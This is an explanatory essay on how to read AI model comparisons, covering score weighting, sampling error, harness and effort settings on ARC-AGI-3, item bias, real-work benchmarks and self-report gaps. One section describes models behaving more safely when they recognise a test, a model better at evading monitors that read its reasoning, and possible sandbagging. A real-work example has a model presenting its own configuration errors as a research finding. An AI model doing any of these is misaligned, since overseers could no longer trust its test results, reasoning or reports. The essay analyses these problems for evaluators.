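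Among the 2,707 comparisons that both versions could decide, the rule's verdict differed from the person's overall choice in 0.6 per cent of cases using their own scores and 28.8 per cent using the averages. Scores from a single other person produced a similar increase, so averaging was not the cause. Because the rule and the overall choices were the same in both versions, the increase must come from how people score the criteria.

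The 0.6 per cent may make the rule look better than it is, because each person gave both the criterion scores and the overall choice for the same pair, and a halo effect could make the two agree. The 28.8 per cent measures how badly other people's scores predict one person's choice, not how often the averages are wrong about quality. An assistant that serves one customer needs to match that customer, but a company choosing one model for all its staff may prefer the average.

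In HUMAINE, the second human dataset, people compared models on task performance, communication style, smoothness of interaction, and trust and safety, and then chose an overall winner. Pan and colleagues used 30,425 of these comparisons. Dominance decided 78.0 per cent of them, far more than it would if the four criteria were unrelated. An evaluator can settle more cases by declaring a trade-off between the criteria.

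They then declared that each criterion should carry between 20 and 40 per cent of the weight. This settles any case where three criteria favour one model and the fourth favours the other, because the smallest possible margin is 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 0.40, or 0.20. It doesn't settle a two-to-one split with a tie on the fourth criterion, where the smallest margin is zero. A simple equal-weight average settles both. The paper's counts give these rates of disagreement with the raters' overall choices, leaving out overall ties:

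| Pattern of the criteria | Comparisons | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One model dominates | 23,732 | 0.9% |
| Three criteria against one | 756 | 3.9% |
| Two criteria against one, with one tie | 2,222 | 13.1% |

Using the declared range of weights raised the share of decided cases by 2.5 percentage points, but the disagreement rate among the new decisions was about four times that of the dominance cases. Because the new decisions were few, the overall disagreement rate rose only from 0.87 to 0.97 per cent. Reporting only the overall rate would hide the weaker evidence behind the new decisions.

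Pan and colleagues also tried a range of weights that gave trust and safety up to 55 per cent of the total. This left a case undecided when safety alone opposed the other three criteria. Their counts imply that raters disagreed with the majority of criteria in 6.2 per cent of those cases, compared with 2.8 per cent when the lone opposing criterion was not safety. Each figure comes from only 14 disagreements, but the difference suggests that some raters gave safety extra weight.

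People who can't name their weights may be able to reveal them through choices. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues inferred weights from up to four of the rater's earlier choices between conflicting answers. No set of weights fitted the choices of two raters. For the others, the inferred weights settled 110 more comparisons, but gave a different result from the rater's choice in 15.1 per cent of those with a clear overall choice. Four choices are evidently too few to rely on. The method also assumes a weighted sum, so it can't represent someone who would reject any unsafe answer, however good it was otherwise.

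### One number or a profile

The main argument for a single number is that a buyer eventually has to pick one model, which means trading one criterion against another even if nobody calculates a total. Anyone who picks Model A on these two scores alone is treating a point of helpfulness as worth at least two points of auditability. If a publisher declares the weights and scales, other people can dispute them and recalculate the total. They can't do that with what Chen and colleagues call a holistic judgement, a single overall grade with no separate criteria.

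A total can also predict people's choices well. In HUMAINE, the equal-weight average produced a winner in 87.8 per cent of comparisons and differed from the rater's clear overall choice in only 1.9 per cent of them. A buyer choosing quickly between two chatbots for everyday use could reasonably accept that rate.

The case for a profile is strongest when users need different things. A bank that must explain its decisions to a regulator and a student who wants help with an essay should not use the same weights for Models A and B. A published total would apply one set of weights to both. It would also give developers a reason to work on whichever criterion is easiest to improve. If Model A's developer added 20 points for documentation in a week, A would overtake B on the raw average without becoming any more helpful.

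But a profile can leave too much to the reader. Even when a report omits the total, most people who see 85, 50, 75 and 70 will compare or average them as if a point were worth the same on every scale, which is the weighting the raw scales happen to produce.

The better arguments on both sides support publishing the separate scores and stating the conditions under which each model wins. For Models A and B, a publisher could say that A is the better choice if a point of helpfulness is worth more than two points of auditability, and that B is better if it is worth less. That statement is true on both the raw and the standardised scales. A buyer with a legal duty to keep records could first apply a minimum threshold for auditability, then weigh helpfulness against auditability only for the models that pass.

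## Whether a comparison between models holds up

A buyer who has decided how to weight the scores still has to decide whether a lead on any one of them is real. Suppose Models A and B answer the same 500 questions about a shop's policies. A gets 400 right, or 80 per cent, and B gets 385, or 77 per cent. If the questions are a random sample of what customers ask, another sample would probably give a different lead.

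### Sampling error in a three-point lead

The simplest calculation treats the results as if each model had answered its own separate sample of questions:

SE = √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n]

where p_A and p_B are the shares of right answers and n is the number of questions. The standard error is 2.6 points, and the 95 per cent interval for A's lead runs from −2.1 to 8.1.

This calculation wastes information, because both models answered the same questions and tended to find the same ones hard:

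| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 355 | 45 |
| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

The 425 questions that both models got right or both got wrong don't favour either, so the comparison depends on the other 75. If b is the number that only A solved and c the number that only B solved, the standard error of the lead is

SE = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²]/n}

This gives a difference of 1.7 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 6.4. Both intervals include zero, so neither analysis shows which model is better. If each of the 75 questions were decided by a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 30 would occur about one time in ten.

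An inconclusive result is not evidence that the models are equal, since the data also fit a lead of six points. A tester using the paired analysis would need about 1,300 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of three points, compared with about 2,900 questions per model if each model answered a separate sample.

A reader who sees only the totals can't do the paired calculation, because it depends on how many questions the two models disagreed on. If A had solved everything that B solved and 15 more questions, the standard error would be 0.8 and A's lead would be clear. But the same totals would also allow the models to have disagreed on 215 questions, which would make the standard error 2.9.

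Both formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. If the test has 100 policies with five questions about each, a model that misreads one policy may miss all five. With a correlation of 0.30 within each group of five, the paired standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.6. Running each model several times reduces the random variation in its score, but the sample of customer questions is still only 500.

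### Equal conditions

A lead well outside the margin of error can still come from the way testers ran the models. Every evaluation needs software around the model, often called a harness, to send it tasks, pass on its actions, and determine what it can remember and which tools it can use.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, shows how much this software can matter. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a model needs on each level with the number people need when they first see the game. A model scores 100 per cent if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

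*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an article by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface, and each model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve the hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

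The choice of setup reverses the order of two leading models:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports all of these except Fable 5.2's 97.7 per cent. That figure is from an ARC Prize results table that does not name the setup, but it is so far above Fable 5.2's standard score that it evidently comes from an adapted run.

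In ARC Prize's view, the common setup shows how models compare under one interface, and the adapted setup shows how well a model works with the features its developer designed for it. The adapted scores matter more to someone who will use those features. But all three models score close to the maximum in that setup, so those scores are a poor basis for choosing between them.

An identical interface may still suit one company's models better than another's. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing context. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8 per cent under the standard setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. Part of the dispute was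 whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked such features.

Mixing the setups makes a comparison much worse than using either one throughout. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in the same column, although the first score comes from the standard setup and the second matches the score from the adapted setup. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

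The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness too much credit. The higher of GPT-5.6 Sol's two official results was 13.3 per cent, on the public games, and tripling that would give only 40 per cent. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9 per cent with the same kind of help, so the newer model must have contributed a great deal.

The amount of reasoning a tester allows can also change a score. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, but on the adapted setup it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at all six effort settings. The low-effort run on the standard setup also cost more than the maximum-effort run, at $38,166 compared with $26,098. With reasoning set to "none", the model scored 35.2 per cent, about twice its low-effort score. ARC Prize gives no error margins, so it is hard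 to know how much of that difference is due to chance.

Extra attempts raise scores too. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. By their own count, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games with this harness. But when a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. A model that solves 60 per cent of tasks on one attempt would solve 84 per cent if the better of two independent attempts counted. Second attempts are reasonable when users would also get them, provided every model in the comparison gets the same number of attempts.

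Access to tools raises a similar problem. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code, and it built a maze solver and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people tested for the human baseline had no code interpreter. Even a small difference in the prompt can matter, as the one-word instruction in bAbI did.

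### Questions that work differently for different models

A test can treat models unequally even when its administration is identical. Psychologists use the term differential item functioning for an item on which two groups have different chances of success although they are equal on the trait being measured. In symbols, the item has this problem if

P(pass | θ, group 1) ≠ P(pass | θ, group 2)

where θ is the level of the trait.

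Suppose an evaluator translates a safety test from English into Swahili. A model passes an item by refusing a harmful request. One item asks how to forge a prescription, and the translator has used a rare word for "forge". The evaluator tests 80 models, half of them trained on a lot of Swahili and half on very little. To compare models of similar strictness, the evaluator first sorts them by how many of the other requests they refuse:

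| Other requests refused | Refuse this item: much Swahili | Refuse this item: little Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70% | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| 70% or more | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

A standard way to combine the rows is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

odds ratio = Σ(ad/n) / Σ(bc/n)

In each row, a and b are the numbers of models that refuse and comply among those that know more Swahili, c and d are the same numbers for the other group, and n is the total. The result is (3.75 + 4)/(1.25 + 1), or about 3.4. Among similarly strict models, the odds of refusing are 3.4 times as high for those that know more Swahili, so the item partly tests vocabulary. A plain comparison of refusal rates could not show this, because one group might be stricter than the other.

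The evaluator's next step depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it is a general tendency to refuse, the translation needs fixing. If it is safety for people who write in Swahili, and they really use that word, the item should stay, because a model that fails to recognise the request could still give them harmful help.

The method has other limits. Testing 200 items at the usual 5 per cent level would flag about ten even if none had a problem. If the whole translation is poor, the other items no longer match the models fairly, and the group with little Swahili will just look less strict. Matching on the English version would avoid this, though a model can be stricter in one language than in another. The method also needs many models, so it won't work on A and B alone.

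The choice of matching score can determine the result, as it did when Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench. A flag is therefore a reason to check the item's wording and the matching score before deciding whether to delete the item.

### Awareness of being tested

Good questions and equal conditions don't help much if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The failure rate on a test is

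q × f₁ + (1 − q) × f₂

where q is the share of items that the model recognises as tests, f₁ is its failure rate on those items, and f₂ is its failure rate on the rest.

Suppose Model A gives harmful help 1 per cent of the time when it recognises a test and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80 per cent of the test items, it gives harmful help on 2.8 per cent of them. If it wrongly treats 5 per cent of ordinary requests as tests, it gives harmful help about 9.6 per cent of the time in use. Model B gives harmful help 5 per cent of the time in both settings, so A looks safer on the test even though it is less safe in use.

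Developers now look for this problem and report on it in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany new models. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This makes the problem harder to study, because testers often check the reasoning for remarks about being tested. If the model can avoid making such remarks, their absence is weaker evidence that it didn't recognize the test.

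These findings do not show how much any score would change in ordinary use. An evaluator could compare a model's behaviour on items it recognised as tests with its behaviour on other items, but the recognised items may also be more extreme or artificial. A better comparison would run the same request with and without signs of a test, such as an invented company name or an unrealistically convenient set of files. Monitoring real use would be a further check.

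Models' awareness of being tested is most serious as a problem for safety scores, because a model may be able to refuse requests on a test that it would carry out elsewhere. This awareness doesn't help a model solve a mathematics problem it couldn't otherwise solve, although a model might underperform if it had a reason to hide an ability.

### Results on real work

A comparison is more useful when the scores predict something outside the test. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

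In their account of an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) define the score as the share of rubric items that the work satisfies, and say that only 100 per cent would justify handing over the task. A model can earn points for the easy parts and still fail. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment and set the limit on output length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models in the experiment.

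A model's lead in partial credit can also be quite different from its lead in finished tasks. Suppose a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one independently. A model with an 82 per cent chance on each criterion would meet all ten on about 14 per cent of such tasks, while a model with a 65 per cent chance would do so on about 1 per cent. Real criteria are not independent, so these figures only illustrate why an average score can fail to show how much work is usable.

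The 17-point gap needs the same checks as any other. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round had only 11 tasks. If the November comparison had about as many, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 13 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the margin would be about 20 points, which is larger than the gap, so the gap would no longer be clear evidence of a difference between the models.

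Selection also affects the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed the basic chart task once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Removing it makes sense for tracking what models still can't do, but it makes a finding that no model met the standard less surprising, and the remaining tasks understate how much of Epoch AI's work a model can already handle.

Index scores also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164 on the overall index, but 164 and 167 on its software part. Small differences are also unstable. By October, Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166, a two-point change as large as GPT-6 Astra's original lead.

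Another set of professional tasks favours a different model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks but call it bad at software engineering. Their tasks cover eleven fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. Epoch AI's tasks include graphic design and planning research. The two results need not conflict, because "real work", like "safety", is not a single property. For a law firm, the legal tasks are more relevant than either overall ranking.

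The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how often people judge an AI agent's finished work on paid freelance projects to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 per cent each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

With 240 projects, a gap of 20 points is about five standard errors even if the samples are treated as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The test conditions deserve more attention, because Anthropic was reporting on its own model and a difference in effort or tools could account for part of the lead. The figures don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so they can't confirm Epoch AI's comparison of that model with Fable 5.2.

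METR's reviews also compare AI work with human standards, but only for code. None of these studies measures a project's eventual effect on a business. A buyer could measure this on a small scale by giving two models similar cases for a month and counting how many customers come back to each with the same problem.

### What models report about themselves

A model's description of itself is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour, although it takes much less work to collect. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, from June 2026, tested self-description with 300 questions about habits that matter in language models, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times.

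The questionnaire measured responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity very reliably, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for each. But the correlation between these scores and human ratings of the models' behaviour averaged only 0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Human raters and model judges agreed much better, at 0.51 on average, so the behaviour differed in ways that observers could recognise.

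| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The models' self-reports failed most clearly on guardedness. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Self-reports did best on verbosity, but even there their correlation with the number of words a model wrote was only 0.12.

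With 25 models, the intervals for individual traits are wide, and the verbosity correlation could be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. Noise in the human ratings also limits how high the correlations can be, but after correcting for it, four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's, so relying on model judges could have hidden part of the problem. Controlling for length and formatting did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. The difference between the correlations was barely significant in a single uncorrected test, so the test needs repeating. Until then, developers validating a questionnaire about helpfulness should include human ratings of behaviour.

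### How much a ranking can support without a construct

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who studied rankings across many tasks with Zhang, argues in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the main scientific product of benchmarks is a ranking of models, not a measurement of how good any one model is. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. He has also studied why they have driven progress despite their faults.

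The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Salaudeen (later a co-author of *Measurement to Meaning*) and Hardt built a deliberately different collection of images. They trained important ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A researcher could therefore learn which design was better without having a theory of "visual understanding" or trusting the accuracy figures.

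Such rankings are harder to obtain for language models, because developers train them on different data and some models have had more practice at the kind of task in the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt propose giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer for someone studying how to build models, but a buyer who will use Model A as it comes may care more about its performance without the extra training.

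The measurement researchers and Hardt agree more than their language suggests. Kane and Salaudeen's group would also accept the narrow claim that, given a good sample, model A does better than model B on further questions of the same kind. Hardt does not treat a leaderboard as proof of general intelligence, and his work with Zhang showed how easily a combined ranking can change.

Cronbach and Meehl's followers want a theory that explains why a test measures reasoning and predicts which other tests should agree with it. Hardt's approach can treat the ranking of models as the result, if it survives changes of dataset, even when nobody knows what trait produces it. Such a ranking is often enough for deciding which training method to develop further. The ImageNet results are hard to explain if benchmarks have to measure a well-defined construct before anyone can learn from them.

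Ranking stability needs to be tested for each kind of score. Capability benchmarks often rank language models similarly, as Desai and colleagues found, but many bias and refusal benchmarks do not. When two bias tests disagree, the rankings alone cannot show which one a company should use to screen job references, so someone has to define the harm. A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough, which is what a hospital or regulator usually needs to know.

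Even if different tests ranked models in the same order, that would not show that the tests measure what they are named for, since every test of "helpfulness" might reward long answers. Hardt's standard suits choosing between models or methods on a defined task, but a claim that one model is safer or reasons better should require evidence that the test measures safety or reasoning.

### A checklist for reading a comparison table

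| Look for | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| A claim that matches the tasks | Replace "reasons better" with the name of the task |
| The number of items and a paired margin of error | Don't rely on a lead of a few points |
| The same prompts, tools, effort and attempts for each model | Look for a result from one tester using one setup |
| Checks for leaked items and scores near the ceiling | Give more weight to new, harder tasks |
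| Checks that items work alike across languages and model families | Look at results for the users and language you have in mind |
| Evidence about awareness of being tested | Don't assume a safety score will hold in ordinary use |
| An outcome from real work, judged by people | Try both models on a sample of your own work |
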